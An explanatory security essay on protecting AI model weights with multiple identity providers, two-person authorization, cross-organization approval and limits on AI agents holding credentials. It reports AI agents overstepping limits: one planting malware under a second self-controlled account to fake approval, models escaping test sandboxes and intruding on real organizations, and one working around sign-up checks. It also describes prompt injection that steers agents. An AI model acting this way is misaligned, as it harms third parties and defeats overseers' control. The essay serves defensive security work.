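Since an enrolled accomplice passes every later check, enrollment has to be at least as secure as the check. NIST describes a suitable procedure for hardware keys. An administrator confirms Alice's identity independently and has her log in through her provider at a workstation the company controls. He then hands her the key and has her use it there. The company could have her log in to all three providers in the same session, with a second person watching. With joint signing or a divided key, each server's administrator should enroll her separately. Otherwise, one enrollment officer could add an accomplice on every server.

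Adding accounts later requires a stricter rule than ordinary account linking. NIST recommends that a user log in with one existing identity before linking another. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker with one stolen account could use that procedure to link his own account and so have the two he needs. The gate should require at least k existing identities and an administrator's approval, and notify Alice through another channel. A waiting period of a few days would give her time to object.

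If Alice loses her GitLab account, she can still get in with Microsoft and Google and use them to enroll a replacement. If she loses two accounts, she should go through enrollment again in person. Li, Cheng and colleagues, in *Practical Threshold Multi-Factor Authentication*, similarly propose letting users log in with any t of n factors, so that nobody has to carry a particular one. When somebody reports a lost hardware key, NIST requires the service to end all of that user's FAL3 sessions and forbids it to ask for the missing key as proof. When an employee leaves, the company would have to remove them from every server's list, and could easily miss a server.

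### Emergencies and outages

Most emergencies call for less access to the weights. If the company discovers a theft in progress, staff should be able to disconnect a storage system or cancel a transfer without waiting for any identity provider. Copying a checkpoint is rarely as urgent, so the gate can refuse requests to do it until enough providers are available again.

For rare exceptions, the company could keep emergency hardware keys in sealed safes, with different people in charge of each. The gate would accept a quorum of these keys for one request, alert the security team and then disable those keys. An attacker can choose this route too, so it must be at least as difficult as the normal one.

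Another reason to back up a divided key is that, under a 2-of-3 rule, losing two shares makes the encrypted checkpoint permanently unreadable. The company could divide the key a second time with a new polynomial and give the shares to five people at different sites, any three of whom could recover it. Putting more points from the original line in a safe would be a mistake, because any two of them reveal the key.

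Joint signing and a divided key also add ways for the system to fail. If both stages use a 2-of-3 rule, at least two providers and two of the company's servers must be working, so the low downtime calculated earlier for the providers alone does not apply to the whole system.

### Networks with no outside connection

The SL5 draft calls for an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any other network, around the most sensitive systems. A gate inside it can't send Alice's browser to Microsoft or download Google's current public keys.

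She could log in from outside and carry the results in. The gate would show her the 32-byte hash of R. She would type or scan it into a computer outside, log in to her providers and bring back the signed tokens, each about a kilobyte. The gate could check them against stored public keys. But the tokens may expire within minutes, and somebody has to bring in new public keys whenever a provider changes them. That person could substitute a key of his own. Every transfer also opens a small path across the gap that isolates the network.

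The alternative is to run several identity providers inside the network. Three copies of the same login software run by one team would amount to a single provider, since that team could reset any account on all of them and one flaw would affect every copy. To be independent, the providers would need separate administrators, servers and recovery procedures, and preferably different software. A company that can afford three such teams could also have a team member read Alice's request and decide whether she should be copying checkpoint 41, which an identity provider cannot do.

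## When the attacker is the account holder

Suppose Alice decides to steal checkpoint 41. She asks the gate to copy it to cluster 7, where she can access the files, and logs in at Microsoft and GitLab as usual. Both companies sign genuine tokens, the hashes match, and the gate carries out her request. Requiring all three providers would have delayed her by a few seconds but not stopped her, because she can log in at the third as well.

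### What a higher k still does

Linker and Basin's theorem holds throughout this theft, since sender correspondence guarantees that one person controls all the accounts, and Alice does. Because she owns them, every token price in the cost formula is zero, so the total is zero for any k. Her chance of success is 100% against each account, and therefore against all of them together.

The additional tokens do leave better evidence. Each one is a statement, signed by an outside company, that Alice's account approved a particular request at a particular time. If her employer keeps the tokens together with the request, the salts and the providers' public keys, it can show an investigator that two companies logged her in for this copy. An administrator could delete the record but couldn't forge the signatures in it. Alice could claim that somebody stole her account, but that is harder to believe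 when two unconnected accounts approved the request. She could still blame malicious software on her laptop, which would explain both tokens.

Evidence of a theft deters people who expect to be around when someone examines it. It deters an employee who has already arranged to flee less, and it can't undo the theft of the weights.

A higher k also makes it harder for Alice to act in a colleague's name. To have the log record her actions as Bob's, she needs k of his accounts, just as an outsider would. But she can get them more easily than an outsider, because she sits near his laptop and he trusts her. Edward Snowden, the contractor who copied classified documents from the NSA in 2013, may have exploited such trust. The agency told Congress in a February 2014 memo that a civilian employee had typed his password at Snowden's terminal, at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it.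 Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the agency's account is right, a second identity provider might not have helped much, because an employee willing to type one password on a coworker's machine as a favour would probably have typed a second.

### Counting people instead of providers

Two-person authorization requires at least two authorized people to approve the same request. Each of them can refuse it, which an account holder's identity providers cannot do. If a rule requires m people, an insider who is one of them must persuade or impersonate m − 1 others. If m = 1, the insider needs no one else, however many identity providers the company uses. After the Snowden leaks, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators.

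SOAP can't enforce such a rule. It can show that two accounts belong to the same person, but not that they belong to different people. Somebody has to check at enrollment that Alice and Bob are different people. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes what can happen without that check. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an AI agent tried to plant malicious software in an open-source project. It hid the software inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

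The second person must also judge the request, not just the requester's identity. *Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006) describes a scheme for employees who have lost the hardware device they log in with. The employee contacts a colleague, who recognizes his voice or face, logs in with her own device and gives him a temporary code. This older practice, also called "social authentication", requires a second person, but she only confirms who the employee is. If Alice is the thief, a friend who truthfully confirms her identity does not prevent the theft.

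### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic has published more detail than most AI companies about how it applies such a rule to weights. In October 2024 it planned to end permanent, high-privilege access to them and grant temporary access instead, according to the policy history kept by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the system it then built. An employee who needs the weights has to

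1. authenticate with a physical security key,
2. give a reason for the request, and
3. get a second person's authorization at the time of the request.

The permission expires automatically after a limited period. This arrangement is close to the bound hardware key, which looked like a better first step than a second provider, but adds a person. Anthropic's stated aim of making "a compromise of any one user account less likely to result in exposure" concerns an outsider who has stolen an account.

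The company's definitions of insiders show why it put the aim this way. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3. It distinguishes two kinds of insider:

| Kind of insider | Definition | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Has neither permanent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Sophisticated | Has permanent access to those systems, or can request time-limited access | No |

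The distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders depends on access, not skill. An accountant who is a gifted hacker is a basic insider, while an engineer who can request an hour with the weights is a sophisticated one, even if she has never attacked anything. Two-party control is for people who can make such requests, so all its legitimate users are sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic doesn't promise to stop under the standard. Alice would still have to get past a second person, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough to stop her.

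The definition also refers to access to systems, not employment at Anthropic, so read literally it could include cloud company staff who can log in to the machines that run the models.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard addresses the danger that many people could use an unguarded model to build weapons, and the company thinks they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic also thinks the few employees who might be able to steal the weights don't change that risk much. It expects the harm from automated AI research to come mostly from models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't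 require theft.

This argument is reasonable as long as a thief keeps the weights to himself. If he publishes them, one theft gives everybody an unguarded model, so the small number of possible thieves is no longer reassuring.

Anthropic has continued to exclude sophisticated insiders through several revisions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers "unsophisticated insiders" and says that defending against sophisticated ones requires more than the company has achieved. The report extends the requirement for a second employee's approval to "other sensitive resources" besides weights, and redacts a footnote about that control. According to ai.rud.is, the August report still lists two-party approval among ten controls and still excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so an outsider can't tell whether the approval rule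 has exceptions. It probably had some at the start, because in May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, recommends a much stricter standard for the industry than the company commits to meeting alone. Once AI can automate most AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. These searches could catch Alice, but perhaps only after she has the file.

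### What other companies and standards require

OpenAI described a similar system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). A service called AccessManager sends each request to approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that holds weights needs approval from more than one party, and the permission expires.

In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), which describes Google's general practice, Adkins, Beyer and colleagues recommend multi-party authorization but warn that approvers and requesters usually work on the same centrally managed type of computer, so an attacker who can take over one machine can often take over another. Two people with identical laptops therefore have a common cause of failure, much as one person's three accounts do. Adkins and colleagues suggest confirming sensitive requests on a separate platform, such as a well-protected phone.

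The US government's catalogue of security controls, published by NIST, lists the two-person rule as AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization". NIST suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organizations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second approval would endanger the public. That concern supports letting one person stop a transfer of model weights while requiring two to start one.

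Thiergart and colleagues make the control stricter in their SL5 draft. At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must be a custodian, who holds the highest of five levels of staff clearance. Candidates complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and both they and their references give interviews. The company screens custodians again every 13 months, monitors their work closely and restricts what they can do after they leave. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in any room with access to protected systems.

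A custodian should be harder to fool or corrupt than a random colleague, but a foreign intelligence service could use a short list of custodians to decide whom to approach. The draft requires only one of the two people to be a custodian, so a corrupt custodian could ask an ordinary authorized employee to approve his request. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and they treat dual authorization partly as a way to make up for this.

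### The two rules together

The earlier invented prices show how the rules combine. Suppose Bob has to approve Alice's request, and that his accounts cost the same as hers: 10, 20 and 50, with 25 for his laptop. Alice can take over k of his accounts, take over his laptop, or persuade him to approve. Let d be the cheapest way of deceiving or bribing him. Her cost is

C(k) = min(c₁ + … + cₖ, s, d)

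If d, the effort of writing a plausible reason, is 5, then Alice has three options under a 2-of-3 rule: the accounts take an effort of 30, the laptop 25 and the lie 5.

| Attacker and rule | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no second person | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Outsider, Bob must approve, d = 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Alice, no second person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, Bob must approve, d = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
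| Alice, Bob must approve, d = 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

Requiring Bob's approval raises Alice's cost from 0 to 5, and requiring more providers doesn't raise it further. Extra providers help only once Bob is hard to fool. If d is 40, the cheapest attack is on his accounts or laptop, and going from one provider to two raises the cost from 10 to 25. A company worried about insiders should therefore first require a second person's approval, then make that person hard to fool, and only then protect their login with more providers.

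The outsider's figures assume that he first takes over Alice's accounts or laptop and then writes to Bob as Alice. Requiring Bob's approval adds only 5 to that attack too. If Bob called Alice back before approving, the outsider would have to fool him without her help, but the call wouldn't hinder Alice if she were the attacker.

### Making the second person hard to deceive

The value of d depends on how closely people read what they approve. The best evidence from an AI company concerns a different task, reviewing commands from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes programs. Anthropic's staff use the agent, which usually asks for approval before it runs an unfamiliar command. Anthropic's February report describes this review as weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the agent's task. The company suspects that users have become careless because almost none of the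 commands they review are malicious. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

Requests for weights are rarer and more obviously serious than an agent's commands, so people may review them more carefully. But Anthropic's explanation applies to both. An approver could work for years without seeing a malicious request, and with each legitimate one would grow more convinced that reading closely is a waste of time.

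People can also give in to repeated requests. In September 2022, an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the contractor eventually accepted one. The login was to his own account, so he had good reason to notice that he hadn't started it. Bob has less reason to suspect a request, because he expects colleagues to ask him for things.

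The choice of approver can matter more than the number. Suppose 20 people may approve requests and each has a 5% chance of waving through a bad one. If Alice can ask one after another until somebody agrees, her chance of success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the gate picks one approver at random and treats a refusal as final, her chance of approval is 5%. Requiring two random approvers would reduce it to 0.25% if they judged independently, but they probably wouldn't, because a story that convinces one is more likely to convince the other. Littlewood and Strigini's covariance applies to people reading the same justification as well as to machines monitoring the same network.

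Random selection also works better than a published roster against an accomplice. Alice could wait for her friend's turn on a roster, but a random choice among 20 people gives her a 5% chance of getting him. Because the gate stores her request before choosing, she has to submit the request that would steal the weights each time, rather than submitting harmless ones until his name comes up.

Bob, the approver, also needs information that Alice didn't write. The gate could use its own records to show him the size of the copy, who owns cluster 7 and whether anybody had scheduled an evaluation there. Otherwise he would only be checking whether her explanation sounds plausible, and she could write a false one that does.

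None of this stops two people who agree to steal together. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' surveys of investigators, around half of fraud cases involve more than one person, and those cases cost their victims more. These are detected frauds, mostly involving money, and the offenders may have needed partners because a control required two signatures. They still show that requiring a second person doesn't stop every thief. Recruiting an accomplice is also risky, since the first colleague Alice approaches might report her.

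### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets happened at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on software that made graphics chips more efficient for machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). He took confidential information about Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems and the network cards that connect them, and used it to support two startups in China, one of which he had founded.

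The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding took thousands of pages. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He began in May 2022, and Google did not discover how much he had taken until around the end of 2023.

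On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Justice Department called it the first successful prosecution over AI theft by China, and quotes John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, as saying that Ding "abused his privileged access".

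Requiring more identity providers would have made no difference to the copying. Ding worked under his own name on a laptop Google had given him, and he could have logged in with five providers as easily as with one.

Two-person authorization might have stopped him if Google had required it for every confidential document. But engineers read design documents all day, and requiring a colleague's approval each time would either slow work badly or lead everyone to approve without looking. An egress limit wouldn't have helped, because a few thousand pages of text are tiny compared with a model's terabytes. Software that detects confidential text leaving the network would have been more suitable, though he may have made detection harder by copying the text through the notes application.

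A two-person rule suits weights better than the files Ding took, because few employees need to copy weights, each copy is a distinct event, and a second person can ask what it is for. His case is therefore weak evidence about how well two-person authorization would protect a model, though it is good evidence that an insider can steal from a leading AI company for a year without being noticed.

The indictment also alleges that in December 2023, while Ding was in China, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building, making it look as if he was at work in the United States. The colleague may have thought of it as a small favour, but any rule that relies on a second approver needs that person to refuse such favours. The scan also left a false entry in the records that investigators use to establish who was where.

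### Approval by several organizations

One version of the proposal works against an insider. In it, the identity providers belong to three organizations with different interests: the AI developer, the cloud company that hosts its computers, and an outside evaluator that tests its models. Each organization vouches only for its own employee, so every token comes from a different person as well as a different provider.

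Alice, at the developer, asks to copy checkpoint 41. The gate stores the request and shows it to Bob, who now works for the cloud company, and to Carol at the evaluator. If they agree, each logs in through their employer's identity provider, and the gate needs matching tokens from at least k of the three organizations.

Raising k now makes the attack harder for Alice, because it adds another person who can refuse rather than another of her own logins. Suppose deceiving Bob takes 15 units of effort and deceiving Carol takes 20. Alice already has her own token, so a 2-of-3 rule requires 15 units and a 3-of-3 rule requires 35, or little more than 20 if one story convinces both of them.

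The organizations also share fewer causes of failure. Bob and Carol have different laptops, help desks, e-mail domains and bosses from Alice's, and she may not meet either of them in person. Two employees of one developer both answer to its chief executive, who could press them to approve something, so two-person authorization inside the company falls short of the standard Anthropic recommends for the industry. An executive can't dismiss the evaluator's staff, although he could threaten to end the evaluator's contract.

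Approval across organizations already exists for more ordinary data. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a Microsoft engineer who needs to see a customer's files must get approval from a Microsoft manager and then from the customer. Google Cloud sells a similar service, Access Approval. The rules are stricter for the signing key at the top of the internet's domain name system. At least three of seven trusted people from outside the organization that manages the key must bring the means to unlock it. They meet about four times a year, which is manageable for volunteers.

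An AI developer would face harder problems than these. Some cloud companies own part of the developers they host, and some build competing models. Google hosts Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. A developer may not want a rival to see which checkpoints it copies and when, or to be able to block the copying. If it hides those details, Bob can't judge the request. Carol may be able to read everything but not know whether engineers normally copy such a file at that time, so she either approves by habit or asks questions that delay the work.

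Each organization also counts as only one party, however many people work there. The cloud company's administrators could make its identity provider issue a token in Bob's name without asking him. That is acceptable if they still need another organization's approval, but a 2-of-3 rule protects the developer from only one bad organization, not two.

The developer's own administrators are a greater concern, because they could change the gate to ignore the other organizations. Dividing the decryption key among the organizations prevents this for stored checkpoints, so nobody at the developer can read the file without outside help. Anthropic already requires partners that host its models to have "access approval controls for model deployments" and protections against their own insiders, so the cloud company would already have some relevant controls. But dividing the key does not stop an insider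 at the developer from copying the weights out of its computers' memory during training, before the checkpoint is encrypted.

This arrangement would suit a few operations each year, such as moving an unreleased model to another company's data centre. Several organizations already have staff involved in such a move, and a day's delay does little harm compared with losing the model.

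## When an AI agent holds the credentials

So far Alice, Bob and Carol have handled every request themselves. But staff at AI companies already hand a lot of computer work to AI agents, and when an agent makes the request, what an ID token proves depends on how the agent got its access. The agent may be working in Alice's browser, inside sessions she has opened. It may have its own identity, with rights she has delegated to it. Or an attacker may be using it to break in from outside.

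### An agent in Alice's browser

Suppose Alice asks an agent to prepare the evaluation of checkpoint 41 and lets it use her browser, where she logged in to Microsoft, GitLab and Google that morning. While she is at lunch, the agent opens the gate's page and requests a copy of the checkpoint. The gate sends the browser to Microsoft, which recognizes the open session and returns an authorization code without asking for a password. GitLab does the same. The gate now has two genuine tokens, each containing the right hash, so it makes the copy.

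Requiring more providers would barely slow down an agent that holds the credentials. SOAP's Signal prototype collected tokens from two providers in under ten seconds when the user had already logged in. At that pace, collecting tokens from five would take less than half a minute.

Chrome requires some user interaction before it passes certain web addresses to an Android app. GitLab didn't ask for consent a second time, so the prototype's user had nothing to click and the redirect failed. Linker and Basin had to use a less secure kind of return address instead. Chrome's rule wouldn't stop an AI agent that operates a browser, because the agent can click too.

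In the cost formula, the agent is another common cause. Let a be the cheapest way of getting it to make a request Alice doesn't want, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads (an attack known as prompt injection). The attack then costs

C(k) = min(c₁ + … + cₖ, s, a)

If a is 3 in the invented prices used earlier, defeating the check costs 3, whether the company requires one provider or all three.

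The agent might also use the sessions without any attacker's help. A related worry is that a model will break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, showed a lower tendency to do so in controlled tests.

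A lower tendency may still be too high for an agent that works all day. If each of 100 tasks carried an independent 3% risk (an invented figure) that the agent would use access it shouldn't, the chance of its doing so at least once would be about 95%. At 0.1% per task, it would still be about 10%. Not every developer's trend is downward. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

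### Getting a person back into the loop

The simplest remedy is to keep agents out of any browser that can reach the gate. Copying weights is rare, so this is a small burden, and a company could give staff a separate laptop for it. Someone will eventually break the rule, however, so the gate should also require something an agent can't easily supply.

The gate could demand a fresh login. OpenID Connect lets an application ask the provider to log the user in again and set a maximum age for the last login. The provider must then include the time of that login in the ID token. The gate must check this time itself, because the request travels through the browser, where an agent could alter it. The login should also have happened after the gate stored Alice's request.

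A fresh login doesn't prove that Alice typed anything, since an agent that can use her saved passwords can also log in. Even if she did log in, it may not have been for this request. Suppose the agent asks for the copy at 9:58 and Alice logs in to GitLab at 10:00 to read some code. GitLab's next token will show a login later than the request, even though she didn't know about the request. And if her Google account relies on Okta, a "fresh" Google login may only mean that Google accepted an Okta session that had been open for hours.

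A presence check is harder for software to pass. The gate sends a random challenge containing the hash of the request R, and Alice has to touch her hardware key before it will sign. The agent can prepare everything else but can't press a button on her desk. Let h be the cost of getting that touch from her under false pretences. If every route needs the touch, the cost of an attack becomes

C(k) = min(c₁ + … + cₖ, s, a) + h

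With a at 3 and h at 20, the cost goes up from 3 to 23. Raising k still adds nothing.

The company has to make sure the key is physical. Some password managers store passkeys in software, and a program can then report that a user was present when nobody touched anything. A gate can require proof of the key's model when it enrolls the key. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint as well makes it more likely that the person touching the key is Alice.

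Most hardware keys have no screen, so when the key's light flashes, Alice can't see whether she is approving a copy of checkpoint 41 or a login to her calendar. If she uses the key thirty times a day, an agent only has to make its request at a moment when she expects to be asked. Requiring a separate touch for each provider wouldn't help much, because someone who has wrongly touched the key for Microsoft will probably touch it again for GitLab a few seconds later. The company could instead give her a key she uses only for the weights and keeps in a drawer.

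Approval on a separate device deals with the missing screen. The gate sends R to Alice's phone, which displays the checkpoint, the destination and the size of the copy, and she approves R there. The agent would then have to control the phone too. It may already do so if Alice mirrors the phone's screen on her laptop or reads the phone's messages there, so the approval app should run only on the phone and keep its key in the phone's hardware.

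All of these measures can work without Alice understanding what she has approved. Suppose the agent gave an outside contractor read access to cluster 7 an hour earlier. Alice's phone shows "copy checkpoint 41 to cluster 7", which is accurate, and she remembers asking for an evaluation there. She reads every word, checks that it matches her plan, and approves the copy, which exposes the checkpoint to the contractor.

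The gate can make this less likely by showing the command's consequences along with the command. It could list anyone who gained read access to files on cluster 7 in the past week. It could also leave the destination blank and have Alice type it, which at least shows that she knew where the file was going. But a signature can show only that a person was there and which words the phone displayed, not whether she thought about the list of names.

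### An agent with its own identity

If the agent logs in under its own name, the company can at least tell its actions from Alice's. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard that SOAP uses, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which calls for agents to have their own credentials and audit trails. The paper also describes how one agent may alternate between working by itself and acting for a user, a complication that ordinary software seldom has.

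Much of the machinery exists already. OAuth is the standard that OpenID Connect builds on, and it lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An extension from 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), covers one party acting for another:

1. Alice logs in and allows the agent to read evaluation results for the next hour.
2. The agent sends the company's authorization server a token that represents Alice and another that proves its own identity.
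3. The server checks that this agent may act for Alice. It issues a new token with Alice as the subject and the agent as the "actor".
4. The storage system reads both names and can refuse the agent something it would allow Alice.

Jones and colleagues call this delegation and contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token contains only Alice's name. With an impersonation token, neither the storage system nor an investigator who later reads the log can detect that an agent was involved.

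The gate could refuse to count any token with an actor in it towards k. The agent could then prepare a request for weights, but Alice would have to approve it in person. This works only if the agent can't reach her browser. The ID token that Microsoft issues through an open session has no actor in it, so an agent with access to her browser could appear as Alice instead of using its own identity.

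Access is harder to control when agents delegate to other agents. Alice's agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, which may call a third. A token can list the whole chain, with one actor nested inside another, but under the standard a service should base its decision only on Alice and the current actor and treat earlier actors as information. A company that wants to refuse any request that has passed through an untrusted agent would have to add that rule itself. Each agent should also pass on no more rights than it received, and preferably fewer.

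Standards bodies are still working out how to apply this to AI. In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a planned project to apply existing identity standards to software and AI agents. Hardt and Heilman's key-binding draft would help with one part of the problem, ID token theft.

An AI agent could have accounts at several providers, but it would normally log in to each with a secret key. If all those keys sit on the server where the agent runs, anyone who takes over that server gets all of them. Spreading the keys over different machines would make theft harder, but the agent must be able to use all of them to do its work, so whoever controls the agent can use them too.

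The tokens also say nothing about what the agent will do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it would misuse the weights, because somebody has planted instructions in its reading or because its training went wrong. A harmful agent and a harmless one with the same keys get the same tokens:

P(k tokens | harmful) = P(k tokens | harmless) = 1

An agent that holds the credentials is equally likely to obtain a token whether or not it will misuse the weights, so by Bayes' rule extra tokens don't change the probability of misuse. If that probability is 1% after one token, it is still 1% after five. Requiring several providers does make it more certain that the agent is the one the company registered. But this is less useful than it would be for a person, because somebody could have changed the agent's instructions or replaced its underlying model while keeping its name and keys.

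### The Drift theft

In August 2025 a theft from Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft, showed what delegated tokens can expose. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and it held OAuth tokens that gave it the access it needed to their customer records at Salesforce. According to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

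*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers from 8 to 18 August. CyberScoop quotes Larsen, an analyst at Google, as saying that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. The thieves did not need to break into Salesforce or fool any of those organizations' employees, because Drift was a shared point of failure.

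Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, didn't mention that thieves had already stolen tokens. On 28 August Google warned that the damage went beyond Salesforce, because the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

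A rule requiring each employee to log in with three identity providers would not have stopped any of this. The employees had already logged in when they connected Drift, and the tokens kept working without them. No AI was involved in the theft, but an agent with standing access to model weights would leave the same kind of token available to steal.

Some limits did work. The thieves could read mail only in accounts that somebody had connected to Drift, not others in the same organization. They deleted some of their queries, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, and saw them target passwords and access keys for cloud services in the stolen data. One delegated token can therefore lead to accounts that have no formal link to it, and such paths are hard to include in a map of who can reset what.

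An agent with access to model weights should hold a token that expires within minutes, works only from the machine it was issued to, and covers one request. Binding the token to a private key helps if a thief copies only the token, but much less if the thief is inside the system that stores both, as Salesloft's intruders may have been.

### Cheap attacks from outside

The attack-cost argument is based on the total work of breaking into k accounts, and AI is reducing that work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes Zero Energy as a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's weaker test network, had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

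| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An outsider using the public version would face the safeguards, and a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours.

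Zero Energy isn't an identity provider, so $168 shouldn't go into the formula as the price of compromising a Microsoft account. But even if each account took as much work as the whole test network, requiring five would only raise the attacker's bill from $168 to $840, a difference that wouldn't matter to a state or even a hobbyist. The attacker could also work on all five accounts at once, so compromising them would take no longer than compromising one.

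The test is probably better evidence about s, the cost of a common cause. An attacker who controls a company's network can wait on Alice's laptop until she logs in, or attack the gate itself. If s has fallen to a few hundred dollars for some networks, the number of providers on the list matters very little for those networks.

Cheap attacks also allow more attempts. Suppose one attempt on an account has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After r attempts, the chance of getting that account is 1 − 0.99ʳ, and the k-of-n formula gives the rest:

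| Attempts on each account | One provider | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 63% | 70% | 25% |

With one attempt, the 2-of-3 rule divides the risk by 34. With ten, it divides the risk by less than four, and with a hundred it increases the risk, because the chance of compromising each account is then above one half. Real attempts aren't independent, since a provider can block an attacker after the first few, and a model that fails once may keep failing for the same reason. Still, a company that expects repeated attacks that take little effort should require authentication from all its providers, or use fewer and better ones.

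Well-defended targets still resist attack by AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, covers tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 39% on the challenges Irregular rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. A well-run identity provider is presumably nearer the top of that scale than a typical company is. I wouldn't rely on that resistance in a ten-year plan, because OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

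Models have also broken into real organizations without being asked to. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models entered the systems of three organizations. A mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models had been told everything they saw was simulated. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

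In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models needed only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Requiring approval from several identity providers would have made those passwords harder to exploit. But one of the models, Mythos 5, also obtained a security company's credentials and used them to reach more of the company's systems. Such credentials are often keys that programs use without going through a login page. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

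Mythos 5 also faced identity checks when it needed an e-mail address to open an account with a public service. It couldn't meet one e-mail provider's sign-up requirements, so it tried several ways around them and finally found another provider that let it sign up. Under a k-of-n rule with k smaller than n, an attacking agent can likewise try other providers when one rejects it.

The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. In separate tests, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations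 in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

An outside agent can't easily touch the hardware key in Alice's drawer. It has to persuade somebody to touch it or find a path to the weights that doesn't require a touch. As computer intrusion gets easier, steps like these account for more of the difficulty of an attack.

### Can an AI be the second approver?

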